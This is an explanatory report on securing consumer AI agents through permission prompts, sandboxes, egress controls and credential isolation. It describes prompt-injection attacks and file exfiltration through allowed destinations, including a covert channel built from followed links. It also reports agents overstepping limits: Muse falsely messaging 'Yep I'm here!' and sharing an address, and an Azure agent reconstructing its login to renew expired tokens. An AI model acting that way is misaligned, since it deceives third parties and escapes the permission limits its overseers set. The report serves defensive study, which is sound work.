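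Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked both the airport ride and the lounge pass, while an "allow" rule would have let both through. The six "never" rules outside the private-information category blocked 11 required actions in total. The choice should have been easier for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing required. Still, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Like real users, they had to choose without knowing which actions would come up.

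The next table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each of the seven actions.

| Action beyond the assigned tasks | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
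| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and that approval is hard to call a failure. A user who accepts an offer of travel insurance has arguably authorised the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original task. Some of Yan's "overreach" may therefore be useful suggestions or changes of mind. But the pattern doesn't depend on the airport call, since the overall approval rates without it are 32%, 40% and 61%. People's earlier answers are also concerning. Before the task, they had said the assistant should never do certain things, yet those who then set an "ask" rule approved 24 of 56 such actions when prompted.

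The last column covers only people who had chosen "ask", because no one else saw a prompt. It leaves out those who had chosen "never", who may have been the most cautious. Their absence can't explain the whole gap, though. In the standing-rules group as a whole, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve each action.

Approval fatigue doesn't easily explain the gap either, since the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts and approved more of them. Setting rules may have made them feel they already had the assistant under control, but there is little support for this in their answers, because people reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference. Yan says the study cannot identify the reason for the gap.

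The results also help to interpret Anthropic's 93%. People who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the overreach. The overreach made up seven of the 18 prompts, far more than a real assistant would probably produce. Had it been only one prompt in 100, the same behaviour would have given:

Overall approval rate = (0.99 × 94.1%) + (0.01 × 40.3%) = 93.6%

These people refused most of the overreaching actions, yet their approval rate would have been close to Anthropic's. The calculation isn't an estimate for Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. It is only partly reassuring, because a user who behaves this way still approves two in five of the actions prompts are meant to catch.

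The simulation limits how far the results apply. Nobody could lose money or files, and the study took about 11 minutes, too short to show whether weeks of prompts would wear people down. Standing rules might also save time over a longer period, because people set them only once. The automated reviewer's decisions were fixed and it caught all the overreach, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reviewer misses some.

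Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more and put all of them in the standing-rules group, so only 16 of that group's 35 members were randomly assigned. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the randomly assigned participants, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action, and 19.0 points less than the reviewer. The later recruits therefore probably didn't cause the result, although 16 people is a small group.

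Broad categories may have been part of the problem. "Sending or publishing" covered both a message to a roommate and a public post about an empty home. Yan suggests that an assistant could learn narrower rules. For example, if a user always approves messages to one person, the assistant could offer to allow those in future. However, in tests with simulated users, a system called Janus turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan reports that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one.

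### One permission for a keyboard sale

Matt Robb, an online consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, learned in September 2026 how much one standing rule could cover. He was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, handle the listing. Meta had announced Muse on 8 September, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot.

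According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply without a new prompt each time. He expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

Muse agreed to a low price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the evening as Muse later reported it to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology, also from Robb's account, and offered to try another day.

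In Meta's first public response, David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was there. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots were not enough at that stage to establish whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

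After a review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said he learned while going through the activity with Meta that his permission had covered a reply template containing the address. Both accounts can be true, because the software enforced the rule Robb had set, and Robb never knowingly agreed to the visit. The failure happened at the first step of the permission system, where Robb was prompted about messages but thought he was allowing answers to questions.

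"Allow Always" covered several decisions that a person selling a keyboard would normally make separately:

| Decision | What it put at risk | Could Robb reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the keyboard was available | Very little | Yes, with another message |
| Accept a low price | Some money | Yes, before the handover, though the buyer might object |
| Give out the address | Robb's privacy and safety | No |
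| Arrange a visit | The buyer's journey and Robb's evening | Only before the buyer set out |
| Say that Robb was there | The buyer's time and Robb's rating | Only while the buyer was still waiting |

Muse sent a Marketplace message in every row, so a rule about the tool couldn't distinguish between the cases. Meta describes separate checks for some actions, including sending email and making purchases, so sending the same address by email might have triggered a permission prompt.

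A check on outgoing data would have the same weakness if it relied on the same permission. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Muse's Sentinel tool monitors what leaves the assistant's virtual machine and looks for an existing policy that authorises the transfer. If a broad permission counts as such a policy, the check shows only that the user allowed messages, not that he wanted this one sent.

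A better rule would let Muse answer questions about the keyboard and require approval before it shared an address or agreed to a meeting. After the incident, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That is the right limit, but it is only an instruction typed into a chat, like the one Summer Yue gave OpenClaw. According to Robb, Meta also plans to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. Clearer wording would show users what they are allowing, but they still couldn't let Muse reply and keep control of their address unless Meta also split the permission.

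### People who never see the prompt

The buyer had no part in any of these permissions, and a permission system that worked exactly as Robb expected would still have prompted only Robb. The buyer believed a message from Robb's account, travelled to the building and waited another 11 minutes after Muse told him that Robb was there. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he and Robb eventually made amends.

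Proposed systems have a similar gap. Nearly all of the 21 that Michael and Roesner reviewed focus on an assistant that makes mistakes or falls for a prompt injection while working for its user. Only one considers malicious users in a setting with several users or assistants. Such systems can check whether the user allowed a message without checking whether the message is true or what it will lead the recipient to do.

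People who don't use the assistant can also lose privacy, even when it works as intended. A user who connects a mailbox gives the assistant emails that other people wrote. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises this concern about friends, family and contacts whose details could enter Muse's memory. Yan's "private messages" belong only partly to the user, because other people wrote many of them, but a permission prompt lets the user alone decide whether to share them.

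Ebrahim Bagheri, an information researcher at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that users can later withdraw an assistant's access but cannot take back data it has already seen. The people they correspond with have even less control because they have no setting to change and may not know that an assistant is involved.

Asking every correspondent for consent would be impractical, because an assistant would have to send a message before it could read one. A provider could more easily have the assistant identify itself when it writes to someone, or require the user's approval before it commits another person to travel, pay or wait. But the user's approval protects other people only when their interests coincide with the user's. Robb would probably have refused a visit while he was out, so the buyer would not have made the journey. In the gym case, Andrew stood to gain from cancelling the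 stranger's reservation, so a prompt would have let him decide whether the stranger kept a place he wanted for himself.

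## Isolating the computer the assistant runs on

Robb and Andrew could understand what their assistants were doing because messages and gym bookings are familiar. Much of an assistant's work is harder to follow. If a user asks it to rename 800 holiday photos by date, the model will probably write and run a short program, and a mistake in that program could delete the photos. Few users would spot the mistake in a permission prompt. Isolation means running the program on a separate computer, or in a restricted part of one, so that it can reach only certain files, whether or not the user understands the program.

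### How isolation works

Every operating system has a kernel, a core program that controls access to files, memory and the network. Forms of isolation differ in how much of the kernel the assistant's programs share with everything else on the machine. Willison (2026), in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, relays Luis Cardoso's distinction between containers, which share the host machine's kernel, and microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own. Programs in an operating-system sandbox also share the host's kernel, which checks their actions against a set of rules.

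A container starts quickly because it shares a kernel, but a flaw in that kernel may let a program out. Microsoft, writing about server software, contrasts this software boundary with the hardware boundary that the processor enforces around a virtual machine. A virtual machine still depends on a hypervisor, the software that creates it and manages its use of the real hardware, and a hypervisor can have flaws too.

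Suppose the photo program goes badly wrong and deletes every file it can. The damage depends on where it runs:

| Where the program runs | Example | Files it could delete | Main cost | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on a server | claude.ai | Copies uploaded for that session | No access to files on the user's computer | Upload files and download results |
| Operating-system sandbox | Claude Code | The project folder | Some tasks need an exception | Judge the exceptions |
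| Virtual machine on the user's computer | Claude Cowork | The shared folder | A second operating system has to start | Choose the folder |
| Personal virtual machine in the cloud | Muse | The assistant's own workspace | The provider runs a machine for each user | Trust the provider with the data |
| Directly on the user's computer | OpenClaw, in many homes | Almost anything the user could delete | None at first | Build any isolation themselves |

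### Anthropic's three products

In its chat product, claude.ai, Anthropic runs the code the model writes on its own servers, in a container that lasts for one session. A component called gVisor acts as a second kernel between that code and the server's real kernel. Because the code doesn't run on the user's machine, it can neither damage nor tidy the files there. The user has no technical decisions to make. Before launch, Anthropic worked mostly on protecting its servers and keeping customers' sessions apart.

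Claude Code runs on the programmer's own machine because it would be of little use without the files and tools there. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, so Anthropic added a sandbox based on existing tools for macOS and Linux. Programs inside it can read files and write to the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Most work within those limits needs no approval, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

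That figure measures interruptions, and Yan's experiment with standing rules showed that fewer interruptions don't always lead to better decisions. Removing prompts is easier to justify with a sandbox, because the sandbox already limits the damage that the unprompted actions can do. Anthropic doesn't report whether users judge the remaining prompts more carefully.

In a snapshot of Codex that OpenAI calls illustrative, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but an automated reviewer checked them instead and approved 713. If the reviewer was right, a person doing the same job would have clicked "allow" about a hundred times for every refusal. A sandbox can therefore remove most prompts and still leave a set in which nearly every request should be approved.

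Exceptions to the sandbox are also a weakness in Claude Code. A process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run without them. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the assistant more often while it works. Supervising this way takes the technical knowledge and attention to notice when a task is going wrong.

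Claude Cowork's users may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic's example is a command that finds and deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp", which few office workers could judge. Cowork therefore runs the model's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own kernel and files. The user chooses a folder to share, and the code can access nothing else on the computer except Cowork's own settings folder. In the original design, no component could grant an exception, so neither a user's fatigue nor a persuasive email could lead to one. Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork outside the virtual machine, but the model's code still runs inside it.

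Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third setting would stop the faulty photo program from deleting the originals, though the program might still overwrite them. A shared folder can contain links to files elsewhere, so Cowork has to follow a link to its destination before checking whether access is allowed. Otherwise, the link could give access to files that weren't shared.

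With a virtual machine, the user chooses a folder to share instead of judging commands. This is much easier, but a user who shares a folder containing all their documents loses most of the protection that isolation provides. Michael and Roesner found that Cowork offered no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder afterwards.

Virtual machines also take longer to start and are harder to inspect. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. Home antivirus software presumably has the same limitation.

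Anthropic concludes from these products that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to judge what the assistant is about to do. It considers both too much friction for experts and too much trust in people who can't read the commands to be failures.

### A personal computer in the cloud

An assistant that watches for a price drop overnight can't depend on a laptop that its owner closes at bedtime. Meta therefore gives each Muse user a virtual machine in its data centres, with a browser and storage that persist between tasks. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes this machine, the Muse Secure VM, as two separate security areas on one computer.

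The first area is the runtime cell, a container that holds the assistant's runtime, its tools and the user's working files. Muse can have root access (full administrative control) inside the cell, but the same identity is an ordinary account outside it. The cell has its own copy of the operating system, and Meta blocks some requests from programs in the cell to the kernel, such as requests to reconfigure the network or inspect other programs.

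Meta keeps the security services in the second area because it expects the cell to handle untrusted material, such as email from strangers. These services include models that look for prompt injection, the store of passwords and access keys, and Sentinel, which approves outgoing traffic. An attacker who took over the assistant through a malicious email would start inside the cell. They would have to break out of the cell to tamper with the security services directly, and then break out of the virtual machine to reach another user.

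This design keeps the assistant's code off the user's own computer, but it concentrates data with the provider. The virtual machine stores the user's files and the credentials for connected accounts, and it sends some data to Meta's model to process requests. Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises a "Confidential VM" later in 2026, which would encrypt everything on the machine with a key that only the user holds. That would protect the data from Meta, but not from mistakes by the assistant.

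OpenAI launched a similar product, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has a dedicated cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot also has its own browser and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI first offered dots to business customers and subscribers to an expensive plan, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

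A dedicated computer protects the user's laptop, but its internal design determines how well it separates the assistant's tasks from one another. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) examines the design of ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July. Work runs each task in a microVM and saves the files so that a later microVM can restore them. Its browser runs on a different service, which keeps the user's logins off the machine where the model's code runs. Dots may not share all of this design.

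The separation between tasks was weaker. Each task had its own folder, and the assistant didn't normally look in the others, but it could find and change files there when a user explicitly told it to. The separation therefore depended on the model's default behavior, which an instruction could change, so it wasn't containment in the strict sense.

Cloud computers also have trouble with some websites. When Shlok tried Work's cloud browser, Amazon's US site rejected it and Google Photos repeatedly timed out. Both tasks succeeded in the desktop app's local mode, where the assistant works directly on the user's files and apps. Users who need such sites have a good reason to choose the less isolated mode, but they may not realise how much more the assistant can access there.

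### Assistants installed directly on a computer

OpenClaw users often start with that wider access. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant is most useful when it can run programs and has complete access to a person's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps. James Wilson, a technology editor at the security news show *Risky Business*, told the site that far too many people install it on personal devices without any isolation. He would want a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules first.

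Few households could set those up. Under Anthropic's principle, isolation should be strongest where people have the least technical skill, but a direct installation has none unless they build it. Without isolation, the faulty photo program runs with the user's access to the computer, so it could reach tax records, saved passwords and the family's other pictures.

Some users have also exposed OpenClaw's control panel to the internet by mistake. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of these panels in a quick search. Anyone who opened one could read the assistant's credentials and months of private messages, send messages to the owner's contacts, and alter what the owner saw. None of this required fooling the model, so better training against prompt injection would not have prevented it.

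An assistant with full access to a computer gives that access to anyone who controls it, including an attacker. Krebs on Security reports that a compromised update to Cline, an AI programming assistant, installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

An operating system can provide isolation that users would struggle to build themselves. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced an early preview of software called Microsoft Execution Containers. An assistant's developer specifies which files and network addresses the assistant may use, and Windows enforces those limits.

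The first preview was due to include two kinds of isolation. Process isolation restricts one program and suits quick jobs, such as running code the model has just written. Session isolation gives the assistant a separate Windows account, with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. This makes it harder for the assistant to interfere with the user's windows or read what the user has copied. It also lets Windows record whether a person or the assistant took an action, which would help after an incident like the one in Yue's inbox. Microsoft planned to add microVMs and Linux containers later, and already offered companies cloud PCs for their assistants.

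OpenClaw can now run on Windows inside these restrictions. That is better than leaving each user to set up a virtual machine, but the protection still depends on the limits the developer chooses. If the developer allows access to every document in the user's account, Windows won't protect any of them from the assistant.

### Where the barriers failed

Anthropic reports that the established components in its products held up, while the software it wrote around them had flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, for example, the company received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded somebody else's project to review it. When Claude Code started, it read the project's settings, which could include commands to run automatically. It ran these commands before asking whether the user trusted the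 folder, so answering "no" came too late to stop them. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings.

Cowork had a comparable problem. Its virtual machine kept the code inside, but a network filter that Anthropic had written itself let files leave through an approved address.

Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Meta's Mac app for Muse on 21 September 2026, four days after the app's release. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malicious software already running on the Mac could change a hidden setting, redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that proved the user's identity to Muse. Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone.

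Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta stressed that an attacker would already need to be running software on the Mac. Wardle replied that a scammer could trick a user into pasting in a command that would do this. Both points are fair, but Wardle's matters more for a product aimed at people without technical training.

The flaw did not defeat the Muse Secure VM, but an attacker with a stolen token had less need to, because Muse would treat the attacker's instructions as the user's own. The barriers around the virtual machine are meant to contain the assistant, regardless of who is instructing it. With the user's permission, the Mac app also let Muse access local files, messages, notes and calendars. If the user granted all of this, the assistant was no longer confined to a computer in the cloud.

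These failures support Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components. Attackers and researchers have tested widely used hypervisors for years, but a company's new start-up code or desktop app may not face a determined attacker until after release. The virtual machines that Muse runs on are an important exception to this pattern.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta engineers found several flaws in the weeks before Muse came out. At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of a virtual machine and read sensitive internal Meta databases, according to a Meta source and internal documents. Several of the flaws were in the standard Linux virtualisation software, which many other companies also use. Koebler links at least one to a 16-year-old flaw in that software that became known in July. Meta's teams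 worked nights and weekends on fixes and reduced the number of internal systems that Muse's machines could contact.

A component that has been in use for years is more likely to be secure, but it can still have flaws. A mistake in the Muse Mac app affected people who had installed that app, while a flaw in common virtualisation software can affect every service built on it until each one installs the fix.

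The harm from an escape also depends on where the virtual machine runs. Code that escapes from Cowork's virtual machine reaches one person's computer, but code that escapes from one in Meta's data centres might reach other users or the company's own systems. Meta's rewards for researchers who report flaws reflect this difference. It offers up to $300,000 for an escape from a Muse virtual machine, while Sheasha reports a maximum of $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

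### Actions through real accounts

Anthropic writes that a compromised Claude in Cowork should be able to damage only the shared folder "until the user adds connectors". Connectors are a main selling point of consumer assistants. Each one is a deliberate opening in the isolation, and anything the assistant does through it takes effect outside the isolated computer, such as on a mail company's servers or in a shop's order system.

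In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, software developer Peter James (2026) describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his own Google Drive. Muse sent 6.8 gigabytes, including internal documentation, memory files, activity logs and the scripts that set up its runtime cell. The archive also contained keys of a kind used to log in to other computers, though James did not establish whether they worked.

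James had connected a Google account to which Muse could send files, and he asked it to do so. The files left without any escape from the container, which shows that isolating the virtual machine does little to limit what can leave through an account the user has connected. James made the request himself and the files went to his own storage, so the case isn't evidence that a stranger could have taken them.

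A virtual machine would also have protected Summer Yue's other data, but not the emails she had asked OpenClaw to work on. Those were on a mail server, and OpenClaw had permission to delete them.

Isolation also doesn't separate good messages from bad ones. Muse was running inside the Muse Secure VM when it arranged the pickup of Matt Robb's keyboard. A stranger received his address, and this didn't require the virtual machine to fail.

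## Limiting network access, credentials and connected accounts

James's request was harmless because the archive went to his own storage. An attacker would want the same files sent elsewhere, and could hide that request in a web page or email that Muse read for James.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Prompt injection can steal data only from an assistant that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content in which to plant instructions, and an outside connection through which to send the data.

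A mail connector alone can let an assistant read private data, receive messages from anyone and send data out. An assistant can also leak data without sending a message, because a web address can contain a secret that leaks when the assistant opens a page, loads an image or gives the user a link to click. An assistant that can read email but not send it therefore still has all three abilities if it can browse the web.

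Most useful tasks need them. Booking the train required the sister's email, the user's card and a railway's website. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, calls the combination "the architectural cost of usefulness".

The resulting design rule is to remove one ability for each task or have a person approve the risky step. McKerchar describes a variant, the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an assistant to do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. This variant covers theft and also damage that involves no leak, such as an assistant deleting an inbox on a stranger's instructions.

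A provider could apply the rule to each session separately. One session might compare hotels on the web without access to the mailbox, and another might read the mailbox without access to the web. This works only if planted instructions can't pass between sessions through the assistant's memory.

Approval is the weaker option, as Yan's experiment suggested. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid programmers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it.

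### How often prompt injections succeed

The three abilities would be safe together if models never followed planted instructions. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 has a 0.1% chance of success. If every attempt independently had that chance, about 9.5% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The measured rate is 5–6%, which suggests that some targets resist almost any number of attempts while a few are much easier.

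Newer models have done better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test programming assistants in July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 working with an automated reviewer. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Attempts at the same scenario probably aren't independent, though, and counting each scenario as a single trial would only rule out rates above about 4%.

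Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any reviewer could catch an ordinary-looking instruction to install a malicious software package. Fixed tests can also miss what a persistent attacker would find. McKerchar cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested.

Results also depend on the model and the test. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models whose weights anyone can download. Without defences, average attack success ranged from 30% to 74% across four benchmarks, one of which counted leaks of private data. People who install OpenClaw choose their own model, so some may be much more exposed than users of the newest Claude models. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested a specially trained defence on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, and on a set of more changeable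 tasks. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on the more changeable tasks.

For an assistant that reads many pages a day, the risk depends on how many of them contain planted instructions. If each such page has an independent chance *p* of hijacking the assistant, then over *n* of them:

Chance of at least one hijacking = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an assistant reads 200 pages and emails a day, and one of them is hostile. If each hostile item has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the assistant, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is about 31%. With one hostile item a month, it is 1.2%. If 5 million people's assistants each read one hostile item a day, there would be about 5,000 hijackings daily.

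Nobody knows the real number of hostile pages. McKerchar cites a Google study that examined a large archive of public web pages and found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempted data theft. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The formula also treats attacks as separate events, although an attacker can reuse wording that works.

### A list of destinations is a list of abilities

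Egress control limits what data may leave an assistant's environment and where it may go. In the simplest version, all traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which blocks traffic to any destination that isn't on an approved list.

Claude Cowork had a list of allowed network destinations, which included Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy that enforced the list allowed the uploads because they went to Anthropic's servers.

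Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as a grant of abilities, because permission to contact a service includes everything the assistant can do there. The same reasoning applies to services that consumers use every day:

| Permitted destination | Intended use | What else the assistant could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Reply to the user's sister | Send private data to anyone |
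| Document-sharing site | Open a travel plan | Publish a private file |
| Online shop | Buy a lamp | Put private details in a public review |
| Provider's own servers | Run the model | Upload files to another customer's account |

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, a string of characters that proves permission. A check on Anthropic's servers would not have been enough, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer.

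Other companies have made similar mistakes. According to Willison, the default list of allowed sites in Google's programming tool Antigravity included one where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

Even a stricter list of allowed addresses can let private data out. Anthropic let Claude's chat product open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site that obtained a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude followed. This fits Lampson's definition of a covert channel, since following links was not intended as a way to send information. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping Claude from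 following links on pages it had fetched, which also made the tool less useful for browsing.

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode to personal accounts, including free ones. It restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but ChatGPT may still read planted instructions and give a wrong answer because of them. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode was meant for people at higher risk and involved some loss of function. Willison praises the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

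The default is looser because a short list of allowed sites suits a company's accounting assistant better than a consumer assistant. Someone who asks for the cheapest tent wants the assistant to search shops they have never heard of, and nobody can list those shops in advance.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested an attack that deceives the user instead of the model. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the credentials to the outside address 24 times.

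The 96% success rate is so much higher than 0.1% because the instructions came from the user, whom the model is trained to obey. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, either an egress control to block the transfer or a file boundary to keep the credentials out of reach. Consumers who paste in prompts from forums or videos can be tricked the same way.

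A provider can remove the most valuable target by keeping passwords and keys where the model can't read them. *IronCurtain*, a prototype personal assistant, keeps only a fake key in the correct format inside its sandbox. When a request leaves for the company that runs the model, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the fake key with the real one. Muse uses substitute tokens in place of passwords and payment details, according to Mathrubhumi. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

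Keeping the key in a proxy protects the key but not necessarily the account, because a hijacked assistant can still use the key through the proxy. McKerchar also warns that the assistant still writes the request. If the proxy doesn't check the address, the assistant could make it send the real key to the attacker. In a safer design, the assistant chooses an action and fills in a few fields, and a separate program writes the request and sends it only to the intended service. The assistant can then use only the services that someone has set up for it.

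The store that holds the real credentials also becomes a target. On 20 November 2026, the security company NebuSec published a laboratory attack in which one prepared web page took over Muse. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse* that the attack sent chats and stored memories to an outside server without a permission prompt, and that the researchers could alter both. They reached the store of logins by combining three flaws, starting with one in Muse's built-in browser. NebuSec said that no real users were affected and that Meta had fixed the flaws before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when Cornelißen wrote. The case shows that untrusted content can attack the software that displays it as well as the model that reads it.

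A thief gains less from a short-lived token than from a password, which may work for years. The token might work for an hour and allow only one kind of action. McKerchar describes a system in which the user approves a payment on their phone, and the software that holds the credentials receives a token valid only for that transaction.

An expiry date on an access token helps only if the assistant can't get a new token for itself. Microsoft describes an early test of its Azure SRE Agent, an assistant for maintaining cloud services. The assistant's token for the code-hosting site GitHub expired during a task. The assistant read its own source code, reconstructed the login process, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. Microsoft has since rebuilt the product so that permission comes from outside the assistant and ends with the task.

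Even a narrow, valid token doesn't prove that the user wanted a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) relates this to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. For example, the sender of an email with planted instructions can't open the user's files, but the assistant can, and the mail service receives only a valid request from the user's account.

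### What connected services allow

One of the simplest limits is a read-only connector, which would have saved Summer Yue's inbox. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows how a proxy can enforce a similar rule for web traffic by forwarding only requests to fetch information. This rule prevents unwanted changes more reliably than leaks, because a request to fetch a page can still carry private data in the URL.

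The assistant's maker can request only the permissions that a service offers. If a mail service offers "read all mail" but not "read mail from my sister", the maker can filter out the other messages before they reach the model, but the access token still opens the whole mailbox. An assistant that only needs its user's free times may have to read every calendar entry, including medical appointments and text that strangers put in invitations. A shop may not let users allow browsing and returns without also allowing purchases.

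Narrower permissions therefore need work from both companies. Sheasha writes that Meta worked closely with each service provider to build Muse's first connectors. Muse can also write its own connectors for other services, whose operators may never have considered what an assistant should be allowed to do. According to Axios, Meta lets users separate reading from writing and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's software can enforce these limits even where the connected service has no equivalent. Robb's keyboard sale was unusually easy to fix because Meta owned both the assistant and the marketplace.

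Mail permissions matter most because anyone who can read a mailbox can often reset the passwords of the user's other accounts, including those never connected to the assistant. An assistant may also need mail access for ordinary purchases. In one test task that Summers and colleagues describe, an assistant reordering a shirt needs a verification code from the user's recent emails to pay. Another of those emails contains an instruction to buy diet pills as well. If the mail service could release only the shop's code, the assistant would not read that email.

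An assistant can already make payments without having the user's real card details. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that issues a new card number for each purchase, so a thief can't reuse a number after the sale. Link could still issue a valid number for the diet pills, and the user would then have to seek a refund.

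A spending limit on each card number would reduce the loss from one purchase but not from 20 small ones. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as a major unsolved problem. A monthly cap would be simple to set for money but is harder to set for information, because an assistant could reveal a home address, a holiday date and an alarm company in three messages that each look harmless.

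### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, distinguishes an action the user requested from the same action prompted by a stranger by recording the source of each piece of data. None of the limits described so far makes this distinction. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design.

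Suppose a user types, "Dana has emailed to ask for a file. Please send it to her."

1. A planning model reads only this request. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's latest email, extracts the name of the file, finds it and sends it to Dana's address from the user's contacts.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the file name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
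4. Before sending, the software checks the recipient and the file against rules set in advance.

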